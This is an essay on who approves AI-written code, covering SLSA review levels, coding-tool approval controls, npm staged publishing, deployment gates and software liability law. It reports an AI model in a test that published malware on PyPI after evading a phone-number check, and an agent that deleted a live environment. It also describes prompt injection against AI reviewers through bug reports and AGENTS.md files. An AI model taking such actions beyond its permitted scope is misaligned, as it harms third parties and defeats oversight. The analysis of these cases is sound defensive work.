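Ruth approved the 40-line bug fix before it was merged into tablewright's main code, and an employee at the payroll company may have clicked a button to approve the new version before it ran on the company's servers. Nobody approved the release, unless marking a version number counts as approval. Projects decide how changes get merged, sometimes by following a standard such as SLSA. Registries decide how packages get published, and whoever runs the servers decides what to deploy.

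### Two trusted people for every change

SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for how changes get into the source code, an earlier stage that SLSA's Build levels don't cover.

| Level | What the project has to do | What its users can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Source L1 | Keep the code in a version control system such as Git | Everyone can refer to the same exact version |
| Source L2 | Preserve the full history, and use a hosting service that issues provenance for every new version | A record of who made each change, when, and under which rules |
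| Source L3 | Have the service enforce the project's own rules on its important branches | Evidence that those rules applied without a gap |
| Source L4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on those branches | One person acting alone cannot slip in a change |

At level 3 the project picks the rules, such as requiring tests to pass before a merge. If Ruth switches a rule off and merges something, the record of unbroken enforcement restarts with the next change the rule covers.

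SLSA's Level 4 requires two-party review. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so no AI system can be one. Either the uploader and the reviewer must be two different trusted persons, or two different trusted persons must review the change. They have to agree to the final version, so a line added later needs their agreement too, and approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. The hosting service has to show them clearly what they would be accepting. SLSA recommends that they review at least the security of the change, but it doesn't require or recommend that they record what they read.

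Tablewright's bug fix falls short of level 4 because the agent uploaded it and Ruth was the only trusted person who reviewed it. Another of the three maintainers would have had to review it too. But if the agent had worked through Ruth's account, the record would show Ruth as the uploader, and a single review by a colleague would have been enough. One fewer person would then have read the same code. A project that wants level 4 to ensure that two people review AI-written code therefore has to give its agents their own accounts.

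OpenFab, the experimental project that turns written requests into code, extends two-party review to an N-of-M rule, where any N of M authorised people must approve a change before it is merged. If tablewright required approval from two of its three maintainers, it could keep working while one was on holiday, and a thief with one stolen account still couldn't merge anything. Requiring all three would make it harder to attack, but all work would stop whenever one of them was on holiday.

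### Whether an AI agent can be a trusted robot

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review when it merges changes. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. The organisation must have authorised the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts, and the robot must have an identity and codebase that "cannot be unilaterally influenced."

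An AI agent could qualify under a literal reading. If tablewright's maintainers ensure that nobody can change the agent's model, program or account without a colleague's consent, then nobody can influence its identity or codebase alone.

But the condition seems to be written for conventional programs, whose code largely determines what they do. Dependabot, for example, reads version numbers, which can't make it delete a security check. A language model can treat any text it reads as an instruction, so a stranger can change an agent's behaviour by adding a sentence to a bug report, without touching the agent's code. Level 4 is meant to stop one person from forcing through a change, so the condition ought to also cover the text an agent acts on.

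Companies that sell agents restrict who can instruct them. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reports that GitHub's cloud agent never receives comments from users without write access to the repository, and that automations ignore events from untrusted users by default. These restrictions keep out many strangers, but they don't stop a dishonest maintainer with write access, like Jia Tan at xz, which two-party review is meant to do.

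AI reviewers can also take instructions from files. Since June, GitHub's Copilot code review has followed guidance in a repository file called AGENTS.md (GitHub, 2026). Anyone who can change that file without anyone else's approval can change how the reviewer behaves. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, partly guards against this. Farrag and Saber found that when a pull request changes the rules for Cursor's AI approver, Cursor applies the old rules or, failing that, requires a person to review the change. Contributors therefore can't rewrite the rules and benefit from them in the same pull request.

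Even with such precautions, an AI reviewer has to read the change itself, including comments and file names that the author chose, so the author always has some influence over the reviewer. People can be influenced too, as when other accounts pressed xz's maintainer to speed up the project. But an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a private copy of the AI reviewer's model, then use the successful one on every project that relies on that model.

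An agent with a broad remit should therefore not count as a trusted robot, but one with a narrow remit might if an ordinary program enforces the limits. For example, Tablewright could let an agent merge corrections to its user guide, provided a separate script rejects any change that touches other files. The two-party rule would still apply to code changes.

GitHub has gone further by letting Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval, as they would a person's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub's announcement doesn't make clear whether Copilot's approval can count on a change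 that Copilot's agent wrote.

Copilot's approval doesn't count under Source level 4 because Copilot isn't a person. If a project has only a general rule such as "one approval before merging", software could now satisfy it.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin and project policies

Many open-source projects ask for a different kind of signature. Contributors agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short standard statement certifying that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. They do this by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to the commit message. The line is ordinary text and isn't cryptographically signed, so an agent could easily type Ruth's name.

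The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off line, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. It requires the person submitting the change to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A kernel sign-off on AI-written code therefore covers more than the DCO's original claim about rights.

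The rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. They agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write this down but didn't commit to enforcing it. Enforcement would be hard, since a sign-off doesn't show how much of the code the signer read.

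The claim about rights is also difficult, because Ruth probably can't tell whether a model reproduced a function from its training data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) collected open-source projects' AI policies. Some, including those of the Linux Foundation and QEMU, a program that emulates computers, center on whether a contributor can truthfully sign off on having the right to submit the code. Signing off on AI-written code can therefore mean accepting a legal risk.

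Other projects have different rules. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone commits it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*. This approval comes before the usual review and concerns the code's origin. The compiler project GCC has banned AI code contributions and will review its policy at the start of 2027, according to It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*.

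LLVM, another compiler project, lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must disclose it, answer questions about the submission and take full responsibility for it. An earlier draft, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, based these rules on the principle that the contributor is always the author. Unlike the kernel's sign-off, the requirement to answer questions gives reviewers a way to check whether a contributor understands the code when they have doubts.

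Most of these policies are written for tools directed by a person. RedMonk found only a handful that deal with agents submitting code on their own. One, from the plotting library Matplotlib, bans automated agents from posting AI-generated content. Policies that don't cover such agents leave it unclear who would sign for a change that no person asked for.

### What four coding tools require and record

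Companies that sell coding agents also set rules about approval, some in their software and others in contracts. Farrag and Saber compared the two. They archived 121 items, of which 107 were distinct documents. These covered four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) and the GitHub controls that apply to any tool's work, and included 18 policy documents from seven companies.

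They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event they recorded who may act, who did act and under what name, who has to check the work, who bears the consequences, and what record remains. They also asked separately whether the software holds the work back until a check happens and whether a person performs the check, because people often confuse the two.

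Of the four tools, two can block a merge until a person approves it, one lets an AI system approve it, and one only gives advice.

| Tool | What has to happen before a merge | How commits identify the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | A person must act, because the agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | Agent as author, the person who assigned the task as co-author |
| Claude Code | In "auto mode," the tool blocks merging a pull request no human has approved until a person overrides the block; otherwise it only advises a review | A co-author line naming the model, which users can switch off |
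| Cursor | The AI approver can approve changes below a risk level that the user has set | A signature showing that the commit came from Cursor |
| Devin | The company recommends human review but doesn't require it | Devin's bot account |

When a project requires approvals and Ruth assigns a task to Copilot's agent, GitHub sensibly doesn't count her own approval of the result, so another maintainer has to approve it. This deals with the problem in tablewright's bug fix, where she both gave the instruction and judged the outcome.

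GitHub's boundary is less firm than it sounds, though. Farrag and Saber also found a feature called agent merge, which lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. A person still orders the merge, but may do so before the final version of the code exists.

Cursor's approver estimates the risk of each change and can approve it if the risk is low enough, whereas older bots that merge automatically apply a fixed rule, such as "merge small version updates once the tests pass," without assessing the code. Cursor's approver withholds approval if another AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention. Cursor warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review. As with Copilot's assisted permissions, the user has vouched at most for the setting that allows automatic approval.

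Most of the controls are optional. Farrag and Saber counted 15 that hold work back until a check takes place. The companies say users can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass 13 of them. For nine of the 15, no company clearly stated the default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it.

Some approvals require only a click. By default, when Copilot's agent opens a pull request, GitHub won't run the project's automated workflows until a user with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises users to read the code first, but the button works whether or not they do. The approval is useful because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, and the TanStack attack began when a workflow ran an outsider's code. But waiting for it slows the agent down. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators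 remove this step.

Farrag and Saber's main finding is that none of the documentation, for any tool at any of the nine events, describes a record showing that the user checked what the AI produced. The records show only that somebody clicked, approved or merged. Yet companies' terms generally make users responsible for that check. GitHub's terms for individuals, for instance, require them to review, test and validate the output before use, although the three documents examined for volume-licence customers contain no such duty. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, even though its approver can now do the evaluating.

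Organisations use GitHub's audit log to reconstruct events, but it keeps entries for only 180 days and doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that only left comments. A pull request's page normally still shows who approved a change after seven months, so Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that the published record could not establish who endorsed it by then. Their main finding still holds, because neither the log nor the page shows what the approver examined.

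The study covers what companies had published by 16 August 2026, not how teams work, and GitHub changed its position on AI approvals 16 days later. Claims that something is undocumented are easy to get wrong. Other readers refuted five of eight such claims in the study's register by finding a relevant page. The finding about missing records was not one of the eight, but it is the same kind of claim, and Farrag and Saber say that other readings of the documents confirmed it. A second person classified the controls without seeing the original labels and agreed with them on 23 of 25 decisions.

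The presence or absence of a record doesn't prove whether anyone checked. Tools could still prompt approvers to name what they had read. Ruth could lie, but she would have to write something false instead of just clicking "approve."

### How npm holds a release for approval

In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which puts a person between the build pipeline and the public. If tablewright were an npm package, a release would go like this:

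1. Ruth registers the project's release workflow with npm once and restricts it to staging. npm will then reject any attempt by that workflow to publish directly.
2. She marks a new version. The workflow builds the package and submits it with the command `npm stage publish`, which needs no second login step.
3. npm puts the package in a queue, where nobody can install it. If the package is new to npm, a placeholder version appears in public.
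4. A maintainer opens the queue on the website or from the command line. It shows details such as the name, version, publisher and hash, and the maintainer can download the file to inspect it.
5. The maintainer approves or rejects the release and completes a second login step. Approval publishes the package.

Any maintainer with publishing rights and two-factor login can approve. Staging does not require a second person to review the release, so Ruth could start one and approve it herself. An automated workflow can use its short-lived token to submit a package to the queue, but not to approve its release. Under staging, the 84 unexpected versions published with the token stolen from TanStack's workflow would have waited in the queue for approval.

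This works only if the other ways to publish are closed. Debian's *npm-stage*, a copy of npm's manual page from June, warns that adding staged publishing alone doesn't make an account more secure. Maintainers can still publish in the ordinary way, and so can a thief with the right kind of token. Ruth would have to delete any token that skips the second login step and forbid publishing by token. *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, by GitHub, which runs npm, recommends the stage-only restriction and approval from a trusted device.

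Until the summer, a thief with a token that skips the second login step might also have been able to remove the restriction. GitHub announced in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) that these tokens can no longer change a package's maintainers or its trusted publishing settings. Both changes now require an interactive login challenge.

Programmers disagreed about how much staging would achieve. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* collected comments from several of them. The security researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on at once, while another commenter called it a band-aid. Others pointed out that it only helps if maintainers use it. Khan has the better case when an attacker hijacks a workflow, since staging was designed for that situation. Staging does much less against a malicious change in a release the maintainer was expecting.

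npm's manual calls the second login step proof of presence, but a program may be able to complete it too. If Ruth had given an agent access to the app that generates her login codes, the agent could approve the release. Even a touch on a hardware key wouldn't show that she had downloaded the package, compared it with the source code or understood it.

npm is also gradually introducing batch approval. A maintainer can select up to 100 packages, confirm the list and complete one login challenge for all of them. Projects like TanStack, which publish dozens of packages together, would find 42 separate challenges tedious and might turn staging off. The cost is that a single login step then says even less about each package.

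### A package with no person behind it

Staging protects packages that have an honest maintainer. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI without using anyone's account.

The model had been given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open. The model decided to publish a malicious package and needed an email address to open a PyPI account. The address required a phone number, so the model tried to pay for one with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, registered an account and published three versions of the package.

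Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The package was reportedly available for about an hour, according to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*.

The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, but now thinks its reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless. When researchers reran the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. The model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

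An approval step like npm's would probably not have stopped the upload. The account's owner gives the approval, and proof of presence assumes that the owner is a person. Here the owner was the model, and a model that can register an email address can probably also set up a program to generate login codes.

The demand for a phone number came closer to stopping the model than anything else. It was a crude way to check for a person, and the model got around it by finding a service that didn't require one. To ensure that a human is behind every package, a registry would have to verify the person's identity when an account is opened, or at least before the account's first release becomes available. This would burden honest newcomers and put off volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous. Users have a less burdensome defence. The rule against installing any release less than a day old would have protected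 all 15 systems, provided somebody still discovered and removed the package within the day.

### Approval before deployment

A deployment gate is a point where an automated pipeline pauses before it changes a running system. On GitHub, an organisation can name reviewers for an "environment," such as its live servers, and the pipeline waits until one of them approves. Farrag and Saber found no sign that GitHub turns this on by default, and administrators can bypass it unless the organisation prevents this.

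Coding agents have begun to include their own approval gates. Devin asks for explicit approval before each deployment through its hosting feature, which is off for enterprise organisations. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks changes to live systems until a person overrides the block. Of the four tools, only GitHub's has documentation that describes a lasting record of the approval.

The person at this gate has a different job from Ruth's. At the payroll company, they need to know that the tests passed on this exact version, that somebody can restore the old one, and that tomorrow isn't payday. They can check these things quickly without ever having seen the 40 lines in tablewright. A bad deployment also mostly harms the operator's own service, and the operator can often reverse it, whereas nobody can recall a release that thousands of strangers have installed.

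The best-known recent report of such a rule for AI-assisted work is about Amazon, which disputes it. In March 2026 the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for engineers in Amazon's retail business, whose website and app had been down for nearly six hours that month. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in which "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor. In it, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

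Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

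Further details make the denial harder to assess. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted before the meeting. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the retail site.

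A senior Amazon executive probably did write down a requirement for senior sign-off on AI-assisted work, since journalists saw the note. Nobody has shown that it took effect. Amazon may have dropped the plan or limited it to critical systems, or the note may have described something less formal than a rule. The case is weak evidence that large companies now require this sign-off, and no evidence of whether requiring it prevents outages.

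The incident that Amazon did acknowledge also shows how hard the rule would be to apply. When an engineer asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand, there is no sign of the AI's help in the code, so the engineer would have to declare it. A senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, but that would have helped only if the request for approval mentioned where the advice came from. If approval depends on what a change could damage, as it seems to under "controlled friction", nobody has to establish how much of the work an AI system did.

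An earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business would have been easier to catch. In December 2025 a tool that customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment." In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can only delete what somebody's settings allow. If deletions had required an engineer's approval, the engineer could have refused this one without reading any code.

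## How law and contract make organisations answer for software

Tablewright's maintainers, the payroll company and Amazon can drop their own approval rules when the rules become inconvenient, but laws and contracts are harder to escape, and breaking them can cost money. Most laws and contracts that apply to software make an organisation answerable for it, whether or not anyone there has read the code.

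### The form that US suppliers had to sign

In May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds back door, President Biden ordered the federal government to buy more secure software. He directed NIST, the US standards agency, to describe good development practices, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies require them. Under OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), an agency could use a supplier's software only if the supplier attested that it followed the practices. The rule covered new software and major new versions of older software.

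Agencies originally had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest. The standard form wasn't ready in time, so OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* extended the deadlines in June 2023. *OMB Extends Timeline for Collection of Software Attestation Forms*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the new deadlines as three months after the form became final for critical software and six months for the rest. The form came out on 11 March 2024, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024).

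The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, had its own version, the *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). The supplier's chief executive or an employee with the authority to bind the company had to sign it. The signer attested, "to the best of my knowledge," that the company consistently secured the environments where it developed and built software, made a good-faith effort to manage the risks of outside components, kept provenance records "to the greatest extent feasible," and used automated tools or similar processes to look for security flaws.

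If the payroll company had sold its program to a federal agency, its chief executive could have signed one attestation for all its products. The attestation would also have covered future versions until the company told its customers that its practices had changed. It would barely have applied to tablewright or charguess, because the form excluded third-party components and covered only how the supplier managed them. None of the listed practices required a person to review a change, so a company whose agents wrote and merged all its code could have signed truthfully.

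Suppliers that couldn't attest to everything could list the missing practices and submit a plan for fixing them. They could also attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor, in which case nobody at the company had to sign. Anyone who wilfully made a false statement risked prosecution under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which carries up to five years in prison. It would probably have been hard to convict an officer who had signed "to the best of my knowledge" without checking.

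### How the requirement ended

The Biden administration came to think the bare statement was too weak. Four days before leaving office, Biden signed an order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). In it he complained that some suppliers committed to good practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software." Suppliers would have had to send CISA machine-readable evidence along with their attestations. CISA would have checked every attestation for completeness and continuously checked a sample against the evidence. The government would have published the results with the suppliers' names, and the order encouraged officials to refer failures to the Attorney General.

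In June 2025 President Trump removed those subsections with an order published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as moving cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or removing them altogether. The form itself lasted another seven months but never became part of the general procurement regulations. The Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025) still listed the necessary rule as a proposal in September 2025.

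On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the attestation form, and they may contractually require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request.

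The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive collected reactions to the withdrawal. Nicholas Leiserson, who had worked on the policy under Biden, called it "an unequivocal step backward" because nothing replaced the form. He said that a signed attestation made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that broke its word, and that the form took only about three hours to complete (the official estimate was three hours and 20 minutes). Allan Friedman, formerly of CISA, argued that a common form helped agencies that lacked the resources to design their own checks. Suppliers also had real complaints. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said that agencies kept adding questions, and that some wanted attestations for products that had long been out of support.

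Leiserson's figure of three hours covers only the paperwork. The work a company must do before its chief executive can sign truthfully could take a large supplier months. James Lewis, a former government official, thought the real burden was the fear of liability. If he was right, the form was having some of its intended effect, because an officer who fears liability has a reason to ask questions before signing.

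Vought's word "unproven" is fair, but his memo offers no evidence that the form failed. CISA's sample checks could have shown whether suppliers' statements were true, but the same administration had already cancelled them before they started. Vought's attempt to reduce the burden may also leave suppliers worse off. Lipner, the head of the industry group SAFECode, warned in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that separate requirements from every agency would take time better spent on building secure software.

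### Defence contractors and the False Claims Act

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the Pentagon still have to make such statements. They must report whether they meet 110 NIST security requirements. The Pentagon's certification programme, CMMC, also requires a senior company official to affirm, after each assessment and every year afterwards, that the company still complies.

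From November 2026 many contractors would also have needed a certificate from an outside assessor. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July, citing the cost and a severe shortage of assessors, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Self-assessments are still required. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses about reforming the programme, and that over half supported the pause. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

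The self-assessments may be unreliable. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. When an annual signature covers a whole company, the person responsible can easily end up signing without reading, as happened with the "robo-signing" of mortgage documents.

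The False Claims Act gives these affirmations some force. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Under the law, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an officer can't protect the company by choosing not to check.

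MORSECORP, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle one such case. According to the Justice Department, it had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, and it didn't correct the figure until three months after the government had served a subpoena. The consultant's finding made this case unusually easy. The Act works best where the truth can be checked, such as whether accounts need a second login step. Proving that someone had lied about understanding a 40-line change would be much harder.

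### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU has gone the other way from the US and made a signed statement compulsory for most software and connected hardware sold there. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places most of the duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under their own name. They arrive in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
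| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will carry out outside assessments |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including secure design, documentation and the signed declaration |

If the payroll company sells its program in the EU after December 2027, it will first have to assess the security risks, design the program to deal with them, and compile technical documentation, which it must keep for at least ten years. It must also fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets the requirements, and puts the CE mark on the declaration. The declaration gives the signer's name and position, but that person signs on behalf of the company, which takes responsibility. Most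 manufacturers can assess their own products, but some sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

The documentation must include a machine-readable SBOM, as Shan notes, but the law requires it to cover at least the top-level dependencies, not all of them. The payroll company would have to list tablewright but could leave out charguess, though it would need to include both to follow CISA's guidance. It would also have to take due care in choosing components and report any flaw it found in tablewright to Ruth and her colleagues.

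One declaration can cover many releases, because the manufacturer has to reassess the product only after a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission published final guidance on 27 July, and according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the revisions make routine security fixes less likely to bring a disproportionate compliance burden. That is sensible, since manufacturers shouldn't have a reason to delay fixes, but it also means that hundreds of AI-written updates could reach customers under a single declaration signed years earlier.

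The reporting duties are already in force and also apply to products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, a month after the fuller notification. A manufacturer that breaks these rules or the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

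### Attestations for open-source software

Ruth probably has no duties under the Act. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) explains that the Act exempts developers who accept donations without making a profit from their software, and people who contribute code to someone else's open-source project. Ruth could lose the exemption if she charged more for technical support than it cost her to provide.

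That leaves the payroll company to check a library whose makers owe it nothing. Article 25 of the Act, which the European Union's *Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) reproduces, is meant to make this easier. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. A foundation, or a company that uses tablewright, could therefore provide an attestation for it, and hundreds of manufacturers could rely on that attestation, though they would still be responsible for their own products.

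Open-source organisations disagree about who should sign. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, describes a group of them as strongly in favour of attestations, because these could reduce duplicated work and bring projects long-term funding. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation, worries that self-attestation by projects could upset the balance that Article 25 was meant to strike. The worry is reasonable, because once some projects attest, large manufacturers might refuse to use any that don't, and signing would no longer be voluntary in practice. A programme in which the manufacturers paid for the assessment would avoid most of this problem. In early 2026 the Commission still listed a study of such attestations as upcoming work, according to slides shown at FOSDEM, an open-source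 conference.

### Liability for defective software

The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers answer to regulators, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law.

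A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Whether a qualified person approved the release therefore doesn't determine whether the manufacturer is liable. The manufacturer also stays liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, and for failing to supply the security updates that keep a product safe. It can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

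Records of review can still matter, because a company that can show what it tested and why will find it easier to answer a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

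The directive would do little for the payroll company's customers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. An employer whose payroll records tablewright had corrupted would need to rely on its contract. An employee who was paid late would mostly have to rely on their contract too. If a similar fault in a medical app led to a wrong dose, the patient would have a claim.

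Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If tablewright caused the wrong dose, the patient could claim from the company that had built it into the app but not from Ruth. That seems right, because the company chose the library, earned money from it and could buy insurance.

### The AI Act and coding tools' terms

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring human approval, but not for coding. As Farrag and Saber note, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, and Article 26(2) requires the organisation using one to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk. If an agent wrote a program that uses AI to screen job applicants, the Act would require oversight of the screening program, but not of the agent while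 it wrote the program.

Contracts fill the gap in the vendors' favour. Christoph Treude, a software engineering researcher, examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. In Farrag and Saber's summary, he sorted their clauses into ownership, responsibility and liability, data governance, and how they described delegation. He found that the documents consistently give users the rights to the output, along with responsibility for its correctness, legality and consequences, regardless of how much of the work the tool did on its own.

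Treude considered it coherent to hold users responsible for the code when a programmer supervises an assistant closely, but less and less so once agents plan and carry out large changes. A user can judge a single suggested line when accepting it. If the payroll company gives an agent a week's work, the terms still make the company responsible for every line, even though nobody there may be able to assess it all.

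The vendors have a good argument for their position. They don't know what the code is for, so they can't judge how much damage a mistake could do. The company that releases the program can test it and decide whether to sell it. But the vendor knows more about how often its agent makes serious mistakes, and only the vendor can change the model. If its terms exclude liability, it has less reason to reduce those mistakes than if it shared the cost. A patient injured by the medical app could recover damages from the app's maker regardless of those terms, but the maker might be unable to recover anything from the vendor.

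Treude also suggested connecting responsibility to particular events in the workflow, which led to Farrag and Saber's comparison of terms with approval records.

### Engineers and Qualified Persons

In some professions, outside rules rather than the organisation determine who checks the work. US states license professional engineers, and the plans for many structures need an engineer's seal before construction can start. Engineers may normally seal only work they did themselves or supervised closely. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to sign plans that are outside their competence or were not prepared under their "direction and control."

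In July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed changing how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a connection. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the engineer whose seal was on the structural plans, and an appeals court upheld this in 1988. The engineer who had sealed the plans couldn't pass the responsibility to the people who had done the detailed work.

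Directive 2001/83/EC creates a similar role for medicines in the EU. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies in a register that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the medicine's authorisation. No batch may go on sale without this certification.

| | Professional engineer | Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|
| What they sign | Plans for a particular structure | A register entry for each batch |
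| What they certify | That the design is sound engineering | That the batch matches an approved product and process |
| How far they can rely on others | On work they directed | On records and audits, if they have good reason to trust the system behind them |
| What they can lose | Their licence | Their right to act as a Qualified Person |

The Qualified Person is the closer model for approving software releases. They don't test every tablet in a batch, which may contain hundreds of thousands. They sign once, relying on test results and on colleagues whose work they have reason to trust. Someone approving tablewright 4.2 could similarly rely on a build attestation and an independent rebuild.

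But each batch of a medicine follows the same approved recipe, so the Qualified Person mainly has to look for departures from it, while each software release changes the design. Engineers do judge new designs, but a structure takes months or years to design, so they don't have to approve a new version every night. AI-written software combines new designs with frequent releases, and neither profession has had to certify that combination.

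The US also has few licensed software engineers to do the signing. The council that sets the country's engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after 2019, when only 81 people had taken it. Demand was low because few jobs required the licence. A law that required a licensed engineer's seal on software would first have to create a licensed profession, and in the meantime a handful of people would be sealing far more software than they could examine.

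### The moral crumple zone

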